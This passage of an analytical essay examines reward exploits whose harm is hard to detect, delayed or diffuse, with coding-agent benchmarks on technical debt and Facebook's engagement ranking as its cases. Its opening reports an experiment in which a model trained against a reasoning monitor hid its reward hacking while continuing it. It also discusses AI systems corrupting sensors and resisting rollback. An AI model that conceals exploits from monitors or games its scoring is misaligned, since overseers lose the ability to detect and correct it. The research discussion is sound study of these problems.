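The post raises a similar concern, that an AI system may learn to tell which misbehaviour people can detect and engage only in the kind they can't. It cites an OpenAI experiment with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When OpenAI trained the model against the monitor, the model stopped writing about its reward hacking but did only slightly less of it.

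Despite the bleak title of his essay, Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also argued that an AI system could not usually corrupt its developers' cameras and sensors without leaving hints that a weaker AI system could recognise and penalise, and that this protection would fail only "quite late". Carl Shulman, another commenter, expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to align further systems and to reverse harms such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks. This is a serious argument for optimism about repair, but it requires that people can check the help they get. A system that makes plans that only look good to its judges would do the same when asked to find exploits.

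Shulman added that if people had lost the power to reverse such harms, they would then lose almost all control over the future. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how people might lose that power. As AI systems take over more of the world's work, he said, eventually "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes", because AI systems opposed to a rollback would be doing nearly all the work. In that case, a long delay in detection could leave people unable to make any repair.

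Part of this dispute can be tested. The reward-hacking post proposes training a model in settings that contain many possible exploits, with a weaker and a stronger model as inspectors. An exploit is easy if both inspectors can detect it, and hard if only the stronger one can. Researchers would train the model against the easy exploits and check whether the hard ones disappeared too. If they did, that would be good reason to think that fixing the exploits people see also fixes those they miss. If the model kept using them, or used them more subtly, that would support Christiano's view. According to the post, an earlier experiment by the AI company Anthropic already provides some evidence that training against easier exploits is not enough.

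This experiment concerns exploits that are hard to see, not harm that comes late. A stronger inspector can notice a trick in a script, but can at best predict a breakdown that has yet to happen. To study delay, researchers could plant exploits whose harm appears after a known number of episodes, and measure how long auditors who don't know about them take to trace the harm to its source. If that time, minus the planted delay, stayed roughly constant as the audited systems became more capable, the result would strongly support the optimists, whereas continued growth would strongly support Christiano.

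Records from real use could also help. For each generation of models, researchers could take the exploits that people eventually found, calculate what share were found within, say, 90 days of release, and note whether the developer or an outsider found them. A falling share would suggest that exploits are taking longer to find, though newer generations would need several years of follow-up before anyone could compare them fairly with older ones.

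## Harm that builds up with later changes: code that passes its tests

Most of the reward exploits that people have caught in programming are tricks that anyone who reads the code can see, such as the program that passed Sakana's test by computing nothing. But an AI system can also solve a programming task honestly, pass every test and leave behind code that makes later changes slower or riskier, and this harm appears only when somebody needs to make one of those changes.

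### How people score a coding task

In a typical task, an agent receives a copy of a project's code and a request, such as a bug report or a description of a new feature. After the agent edits the code, a scoring program runs tests that give the software inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. Some designers hide the tests so that the agent can't write code that works only on the tested inputs. Whether or not the tests are hidden, they check what the software does at the time of scoring. The scorer runs them once and records a pass or a fail, and usually nobody works on that copy of the code again.

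Programmers also care whether other people can understand the code, extend it when needs change, and alter one part without breaking another. They call the extra work that results later from neglecting these things technical debt. In the factory example, passing the tests corresponds to this month's profit (W) and technical debt to next year's repair bills (L).

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, built a project that relies on a function for adding two numbers. They asked AI systems to extend the function in three steps, first to whole numbers, then to two formats for decimals, then to very large whole numbers. Of the 23 configurations (a model, with or without tools for working in the code), 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each format. One general definition would have handled all the formats, including any added later. Both solutions pass every test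 because both add correctly, but the separate copies require another one for each new format.

The researchers wrote 21 cases like this, each with hidden tests and a hidden check of how the agent structured the code. Out of 483 attempts, 64 passed the tests but failed the structural check, which is 13 percent of all attempts and about 27 percent of those that passed the tests. Each case contains a tempting shortcut by design, so these figures don't measure how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary work.

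### Changes that maintainers would turn down

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes (pull requests) to merge. They have to maintain whatever they accept, so they consider much that the tests don't check.

In March 2026 METR published a comparison of the two standards on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 projects. An automated grader scores each proposed fix by running tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 of the issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

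Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent. METR reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of that baseline, so a model scores 50 percent if maintainers accept 34 percent of its changes.

On this adjusted scale, the automated grader's pass rate was on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI pull requests that pass the tests. The maintainers also looked at a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid fix.

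The maintainers mainly rejected changes that did not properly fix the issue, broke other code, or were poor in quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Only the poor-quality changes clearly belong in this section. A change that doesn't fix the bug is wrong on the first day, and a better test would have caught it. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more of the failures were due to quality alone. By the maintainers' standards, GPT-5 wrote markedly worse code than the Anthropic models.

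METR gave each agent one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainers' comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR found some evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

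Some newer benchmarks include a reviewer's judgement in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, describes a benchmark that gives zero to any solution with a fault that would make a maintainer stop the review. On its 50 hardest tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* include a test that requires both correctness and good taste. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 leads that test with 39.3 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 36.8 percent. Snorkel AI dropped five tasks from the score because agents kept doing things like copying the fix from a newer published version of the software. These results suggest the standard is still hard to meet, but it is not possible to tell from a combined score how many solutions worked but failed on quality alone.

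### Agents that build on their own code

A maintainer who rejects working code for its quality is predicting that it will cause trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for that trouble directly by having the agent make the later changes itself. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total, between three and eight per problem. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the code it left at the previous one, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code, and the tests are hidden from it.

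One problem asks for a program that searches through code. It develops as follows:

1. The program searches a folder of Python files for exact text or for a text pattern, and prints the position of every match. A short program that looks only for file names ending in ".py" can earn full marks.
2. It must also search JavaScript and C++ files, and some search rules apply only to certain languages. An agent that wrote Python into the program at the first checkpoint now has to find each place where it did so and add conditions.
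3. It must find patterns with placeholders, where "$X" stands for any single piece of code and has to match the same text each time it appears. Searching through plain text is no longer enough, because the program has to know where a piece of code begins and ends. It therefore needs a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a file, for each of the three languages.
4. It must select code by further kinds of rule, and automatically rewrite what it finds.
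5. It must support Go, Rust and Java as well.

An agent that designed a common interface for languages early on can add three parsers at the last checkpoint and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Without that interface, the agent has to revisit every part of the program that handles languages separately. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues reproduce, one function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with a branch for each kind of rule and further branches for each place a match can come from. Both designs would have scored the same on the first checkpoint's tests.

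To follow this kind of decline, the researchers compute two measures, neither of which affects the agent's score. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), a standard measure that counts the separate paths through a function and so rises with each added branch or loop. Each function *f* gets a mass that also reflects its length in lines:

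mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has eight functions, each 25 lines long with a complexity of 5. Each has a mass of 5 × 5 = 25, and erosion is 0. If an agent adds a feature by writing two more functions of the same size and complexity, erosion stays at 0. If it adds the feature to an existing function instead, that function might grow to 49 lines with a complexity of 15, giving it a mass of 15 × 7 = 105. The other seven functions have a combined mass of 175, so erosion rises to 105 ÷ 280, or 0.375.

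The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. A line that does both counts once.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, none of which completed any of the 36 problems from start to finish. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8 percent). This count is strict because each checkpoint includes all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of checkpoints when only the new tests count, and 66.8 percent when only the tests of the main requested features count. Across models, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem.

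Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In the worst example the researchers describe, the main function of a resource-management program built by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Seven command options each had their own pair of nearly identical branches, and the model never wrote a shared helper for them.

Programs that people write get messier too. For comparison, the researchers sampled 13,667 commits (saved sets of changes) from the histories of 473 Python projects, ranging from hobby code to major frameworks.

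| | Human projects | Agents on SlopCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |

The first two rows are more convincing than the next two. A step for an agent is a new set of requirements for a small program, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled commits, so the two involve different amounts of work. The human projects are also ones that people kept maintaining, and the sample may miss badly built projects that were abandoned. A high score also isn't always a fault. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, higher than the average for agents, because it keeps a separate file for each family of models.

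A more serious weakness is that erosion hardly predicted whether an agent would pass the next checkpoint (correlation −0.02) and only weakly predicted that checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. So the study shows that agents' code becomes more tangled, but not that the tangling caused their later failures. A handful of checkpoints may be too few for the tangling to matter, or erosion may be a poor measure of the problem.

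*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives more direct evidence that an agent's own earlier code hurts its later performance. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they added one round of changes to a correct reference program than when they built on their own code over several rounds. Part of that gap comes from ordinary bugs and missed requirements that carry over, so not all of it is technical debt.

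### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes models released after the original experiments. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints passed, strict count | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
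| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra's best result is 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5's. Verbosity has fallen considerably and is now below the human average in Astra's best run. Erosion has not clearly improved, and every model here is well above the human average of 0.34.

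The two rows for Opus 5.5 show that the score does little to reward tidy code. At extra-high effort, the model's code was much less eroded than at medium effort, but it passed slightly fewer checkpoints and cost $4.17 per checkpoint instead of $0.99. A customer choosing by price and pass rate would pick medium effort, despite its more eroded code.

### Whether training is to blame

None of these studies shows that the reward used in training taught agents to write code like this, because they tested finished models and did not vary that reward. The habit could have come from elsewhere, such as the human-written code that models learn to imitate. The instructions could also be partly responsible, since Orlanski and colleagues' standard prompt told the agent to satisfy the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." The studies do show that two programs that behave alike get the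 same marks even if one will be far harder to change, so training on those marks would not correct a bad habit, wherever it came from.

Training would encourage the habit only if messy code scored better. Experiments with prompts give weak evidence on this. The researchers gave three OpenAI models either a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, such as overgrown functions and needless checks, or one telling them to plan before coding. Both produced cleaner code. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But in most cases the code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate, so the prompts mainly gave agents a better starting point.

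The prompts also raised costs by 12 percent on average, and the strict pass rate fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed level in the other. If writing tidier code really lowers a model's pass rate, messy code is an exploit by the test given earlier, because avoiding the harm lowers the reward. Otherwise, the mess is a side effect. These results are too weak to settle which it is. The average loss with the list of bad habits was 2.4 points, fewer than five of the 196 checkpoints, and most of it came from one model. With the planning prompt, agents did slightly better on the tests of main features.

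### Agent-written code in real projects

Benchmarks compress years of maintenance into a few hours. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied changes over real time in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It covered 806 projects that had saved a Cursor configuration file, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, and used the date of that file as the date of adoption. It compared how these projects and 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted Cursor changed over the same months, in order to remove trends that affected both groups.

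In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as the researchers would otherwise have expected, but after two months the gain had disappeared. Warnings from static analysis software, which inspects code without running it, rose by 30 percent, and code complexity rose by about 41 percent. Both increases lasted. A second statistical model suggested that projects with more warnings and complexity went on to add less code, so the problems that built up in the fast months probably helped cause the slowdown.

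The study did not assign Cursor at random, so the projects that adopted it may have differed in ways the matching missed. The researchers also could not see how much anyone used it, half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and the tools are now old. Still, the timing fits harm that builds up, and a team that judged Cursor after one month would have considered it a great success.

It also took a while to measure. He and colleagues knew of no earlier research that had systematically tracked the quality of whole projects after they adopted such tools, and their paper appeared in November 2025, about fifteen months after the main wave of adoption began. Some teams must have noticed their own slowdown well before then, but a single team has no comparison group and could easily blame a busy month or a difficult feature.

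Studies that follow individual agent-written files are more reassuring. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by AI agents with 508 human-written files from the same 100 projects, following each for at least six months. In the first month, people and agents changed the AI-written files about half as often as the human-written ones, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 12 percent of the changes to AI-written files and 17 percent of the changes to human-written files. Adding features was the most common reason to change an AI-written file. Human developers made 83 percent of the changes to the AI-written files, so if that code is hard to work with, people do most of the extra work.

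A file may rarely change because its code is good, because developers find it hard to follow and leave it alone, or because nobody runs it. Sawada and colleagues warn against treating a rarely changed file as a sound one. Harm that appears only when someone changes the code is hard to detect in files that people avoid changing, because those files produce no evidence of it.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports different results. Xia and Miller followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agent-written lines disappeared at about the same rate as human-written ones, but needed corrections at about 1.5 times the rate. The correction rate seems to conflict with Sawada's finding on bug fixes. Sawada and colleagues sampled at most ten files of each kind per project and left out OpenAI's Codex, whose work they could not identify reliably.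 Xia and Miller's larger study probably deserves more weight on this point, although people may also give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves.

The length of the follow-up also matters. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that Kraishan followed each pull request for 90 days and found that no agent's code needed more follow-up changes than human code, although projects more often reversed changes by Devin, Cognition's agent. Another study it describes stopped at three weeks. Studies this short can catch code that fails quickly, but would miss most of the harm from a design that makes it harder to add a feature a year later.

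Despite its title, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a study plan and has no results yet. The plan is to have agents redo fixes that human developers made before 2021, then compare how technical debt grows over successive releases of each version. That would address the question here more directly than most existing work. The evidence so far is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, a review of 24 studies by Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), found both improvements and risks.

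The cleanest way to measure the harm would be to give the same program to new developers and time them. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment like this. Some developers extended a web application with an AI assistant and others without one, and the researchers then randomly assigned new developers to continue from one of the results without AI help. The assistants in that experiment completed code or answered questions in a chat, and the paper calls for similar work on agents.

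### What a first-day inspection can catch

Much of this debt is visible as soon as the agent finishes, so when such faults go unnoticed for a year, it is because nobody looked for them. METR's maintainers could reject poor code right away. A program can count duplicated lines and overgrown functions in seconds. Zhu and colleagues wrote structural checks that ran automatically, including one that searched for signs that an agent had duplicated an existing routine.

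Agents can also act on these warnings. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received reports on the complexity of their code as they worked. Compared with a simple reminder, the reports lowered erosion for all four models on SlopCodeBench and on another benchmark, Commit0. On SlopCodeBench, agents that received only the complexity reports went back and edited 87 to 94 percent of the functions the reports flagged, and erosion did not exceed 0.022 at any checkpoint. The lowest average erosion that Orlanski and colleagues reached with a prompt was 0.21.

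Erosion as low as 0.022 is also a reason for caution, since it is far below the average in well-kept human projects. An agent can reduce erosion by cutting one long function into a dozen pieces that make sense only together. Once people reward a low number, it becomes a proxy like any other. Because erosion barely predicted later success in the first place, a team that pushed it close to zero could not be sure that it had made the next change any easier. (How far people can rely on early signals in general is a separate question.)

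Human reviewers can judge whether the pieces make sense, but they have limited time, and a tool that triples the amount of new code also triples what they have to read. A study by He and colleagues identifies checking quality as a major bottleneck for Cursor's early adopters. Even a careful reviewer would miss some faults. Zhu and colleagues found that problems such as one component taking on too many jobs often show up only after several rounds of changes, because the first version looks acceptable. The configurations they tested solved 54 percent of the cases that needed a single change and 21 percent of those with several steps.

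The code-search program shows how even a careful reviewer can miss such a fault. At the first checkpoint, a tool that handles only Python is short and easy to read. If nobody ever asks for another language, it is arguably the better design, and requiring a general way to add languages would waste everyone's time. The same code becomes a burden if someone later asks for JavaScript, which the reviewer has no way to predict.

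## Harm spread over many people: feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed, the stream of posts that a service chooses for each user, can do harm too small for any one user to notice. Services typically rank posts by engagement, meaning clicks, comments, shares and viewing time, which they treat as a measure of how much people value what they see.

### From prediction to feed

A program called a ranker decides the order. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

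1. The ranker collects posts the user could see, such as those from friends, groups and pages the user follows.
2. For each post, it predicts the chance that this user will take each of several actions, such as liking the post or commenting on it.
3. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen for that action, and adds up the results to get the post's score.
4. It puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed.
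5. The service records what the user does, and the company retrains the ranker on those records.

Facebook's weights from early 2018 are public because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on those documents, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. A significant comment had at least about five different words.

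Suppose a ranker applies these weights to two posts, one in which a nurse explains how to treat a kitchen burn and another in which someone writes that drivers from the next town are idiots. The chances below are invented.

| Action | Weight | Burn advice: chance | Burn advice: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 4% | 0.20 |
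| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Score | | | 0.55 | | 1.45 |

The insult scores well over twice as much as the burn advice and goes to the top. Suppose 80 percent of the people who read the burn advice would say it was worth their time, but only 30 percent of those who read the insult would. The scores would be the same if those figures were reversed, because the ranker counts only actions. More than four-fifths of the insult's points come from the 4 percent of readers who stop to argue, and the other 96 percent see the post because of them.

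The predictions in this example are perfectly accurate, so a better predictor would not help, but different weights could. If a comment were worth less than about 4.3 points, the burn advice would rank first. Facebook also multiplied the points by a figure for how close the people involved were, 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If the nurse's readers are her friends and the people arguing are all strangers to the man who wrote the insult, his score falls to 0.44 and the burn advice ranks first. If the people arguing belong to the same group as he does, his score falls only to 0.73 and the insult still ranks first.

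Suppose the insult leaves each reader irritable for one minute. Nobody would mention a bad minute or trace it to a particular post. But if ten million people read the post, the irritation adds up to about 19 years. The insult also gives the drivers from the next town, who may never have used the service, a worse reputation, and neither harm affects the score.

Retraining on the records can make the problem worse. The records cover only the posts that the ranker showed, and a user who sees more arguments will probably comment on more of them, so the next version predicts more comments from that user. The simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built had a similar feedback loop.

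### How producers respond

People who write posts can see which ones do well, and many depend on the traffic. If a local newspaper finds that its one quarrelsome story a week reaches more people than everything else it publishes, it has a reason to run three a week. The ranker then has more quarrelsome stories to choose from, and even readers who see the newspaper's posts in chronological order get more of them.

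*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, describes an email that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, sent to a senior Facebook official in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals had trouble finding readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

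Political parties made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of Facebook's new ranking. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers much the same.

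These claims come from sources with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic from all sources had fallen 13 percent in the first half of 2018, so it had reasons to dislike the new ranking, and a political party that has become more negative may want to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent in 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking. The complaints are more convincing together, because publishers and parties in several countries independently described the same incentive.

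### A model in which random recommendation does better

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analysed the contest between producers mathematically. Each creator in their model makes one piece of content and chooses its quality, *q*, and the amount of gaming, *g*. Gaming means tricks, such as misleading headlines, that raise engagement but make the content worse for users. In the researchers' main example:

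- Engagement is *q* + *g*, so the platform's measure treats tricks and quality alike.
- The creator's cost is *q* + γ*g*, where γ is less than 1, so tricks are cheaper than quality.
- The content's value to a user is *q* − *g*/*t* + α, where *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the value of content that nobody put any effort into.

The user would refuse any piece worth less than zero to them, so the platform recommends the piece with the highest engagement among the rest. A creator earns 1 whenever the platform recommends their piece.

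In an example with two creators and identical users, where *t* = 5, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, a creator who wants more engagement starts with tricks, which cost a tenth as much as quality. When the amount of tricks, *g*, reaches 5, at a cost of 0.5, the value to the user has fallen from 1 to 0. Beyond that, the creator has to add one unit of quality for every five more units of tricks, or the user will leave. The added quality only offsets the added tricks, so the value to the user stays at 0.

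Neither creator can settle on a fixed amount of effort, because the other would then do slightly more and win. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each chooses a random amount of effort between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The platform recommends the creator who puts in more effort. Three times in four, that creator's effort is above 0.5 and the user gets zero points. In the remaining cases the user gets a third of a point on average, so the overall average is about 0.08.

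If the platform instead chooses at random among acceptable pieces, extra effort does not improve a creator's chances, so neither creator makes any effort and the user gets 1. If the platform could rank by quality alone, the creators would compete on quality and use no tricks.

| The platform ranks by | What creators do | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Compete mainly on tricks | 0.08 |
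| Nothing (random choice) | Make no effort | 1.00 |
| Quality | Compete on quality | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random recommendation in some cases. The result depends heavily on α. If α were zero, effortless content would be worth nothing and random recommendation would give users nothing. Engagement ranking could not do worse, because users never accept content that leaves them worse off. A positive α seems reasonable for a social network, where a friend's holiday snapshot takes no effort and may be what people came to see. It is less reasonable for news, which is worth little if nobody has checked it.

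The model also favors engagement ranking by assuming that users know what a piece of content is worth to them before they consume it, which the researchers call a simplification. This rules out harm that users do not notice, so real users could end up below zero. On the other hand, creators in the model make good things only to win recommendations, whereas many real creators also care about their work or their reputation.

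When users differ in their tolerance for tricks, a platform can get more engagement by ranking by quality than by ranking by engagement, because creators respond to the change. But platforms usually cannot observe quality, which is why they use engagement.

The researchers tested the prediction that content with more tricks also tends to be higher quality, because creators need quality to keep users from leaving. They used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated how angry a tweet's author seemed. They treated anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of favourites as a proxy for quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 for tweets from the engagement-ranked feed. It is also hard to interpret, because people may favourite a tweet for its anger.

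### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. In November 2017 the team responsible for the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, adopted a new goal called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and had a little over a month to decide how much each action should count toward it.

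In a note dated 21 December 2017, staff described how they had done it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of interaction they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more the people who wrote them would post. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. That was a serious gap because a furious comment got the same 30 points as a kind one.

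Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented it as a sacrifice, saying people would spend less time on Facebook but get more value from that time. A spokeswoman said Facebook had first tested three versions on some of its users. Those tests would probably have missed much of the response from publishers and political parties, because they had little reason to change what they made while most of their audience still saw the old ranking.

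Facebook's tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Content from close friends was also more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

In November 2018, after Peretti's email, a researcher wrote a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The pattern held when the researcher looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher concluded that the financial incentives Facebook had created did not appear to match its mission. On 1 April 2019, two researchers reported the complaints from European parties. That month, a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", posts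 that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author.

Another internal note, dated 6 November 2019, reviewed the first two years and described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue and daily use. According to Metz, its reservations were mostly about growth. For example, MSI had reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team no longer thought it was an effective way to increase visits. The measures in this note would have shown little sign of what the parties were complaining about.

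In the spring of 2020 Facebook reduced the weight given to predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, but only for posts about health and civic matters and in a few countries. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change. After briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it but did not want to pursue it if it reduced engagement. She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

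That condition suggests that the problem was a reward exploit and not a side effect. If Facebook could have removed the harm without lowering its MSI score, the score would have given Zuckerberg no reason to hesitate. Facebook had already cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and by the autumn of 2020 it planned to cut it to zero. Staff had considered half a point, and asked the communications department which figure would be easier to defend publicly.

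The public learned most of this in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published its investigation. A few weeks earlier, Facebook had announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Facebook defended the change in a statement quoted by Fox Business in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The spokesperson cited research showing that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that engaging with friends and family on the platform was better for people than the alternative. Another spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey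 and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to track down such problems.

The point about long-running divisions is fair, but Facebook's staff had claimed only that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be more negative. That could be true even if most political hostility has other causes.

### Project Mercury

Facebook also studied what happened to people who stopped using it, in a project code-named Mercury that it began in 2019 and worked on with the survey firm Nielsen. Lawyers for US school districts that are suing Facebook's parent company, Meta, and other companies described the results in a November 2025 court filing. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others, according to documents cited by the lawyers and quoted in Insurance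 Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

The lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work, never published the results and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee allegedly worried that staying silent would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes. The documents behind these allegations were not public when the filing appeared.

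Meta says the study was a pilot that failed. In posts reproduced in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), company spokesman Andy Stone said that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He said the researchers had designed the study to overcome such expectation effects and ended it because the pilot showed they had not done so.

This criticism of the method is reasonable, because participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report feeling better. But a failed pilot is normally a reason to design a better study, and Meta's explanation does not show why it dropped the question. Even if the result is sound, it concerns a week without any of Facebook, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the ranking.

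### The verdict and the settlements of 2026

Courts began to consider such harms in 2026. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Meta has appealed (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*), and YouTube is appealing too, according to The Pulse of NH's *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles*.

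A verdict like this is a legal judgment, not a scientific finding. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in one person's troubles, and they could not observe how she would have grown up without Instagram. Only nine of the twelve had to agree on each claim, and two consistently disagreed with the rest. Meta pointed to KGM's turbulent home life and argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

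The verdict also has little bearing on what rankers show. US law protects companies from liability for what their users post, so the judge told the jury to disregard the content KGM had seen. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as notifications, autoplay and endless feeds.

Meta's largest settlement came on 26 August 2026, during a federal trial in Oakland, California. A group of states had accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. The settlement is worth up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge approved the deal the same day, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* gives a more exact total of $17.1 billion.

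Many reports give Meta's own total of $18 billion. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) breaks this into about $12.7 billion for the states and $5.3 billion that depends on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps. *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (News Anyway, 2026) attributes the difference to a separate settlement with Texas. This is consistent with California's published list of participating states, which does not include Texas.

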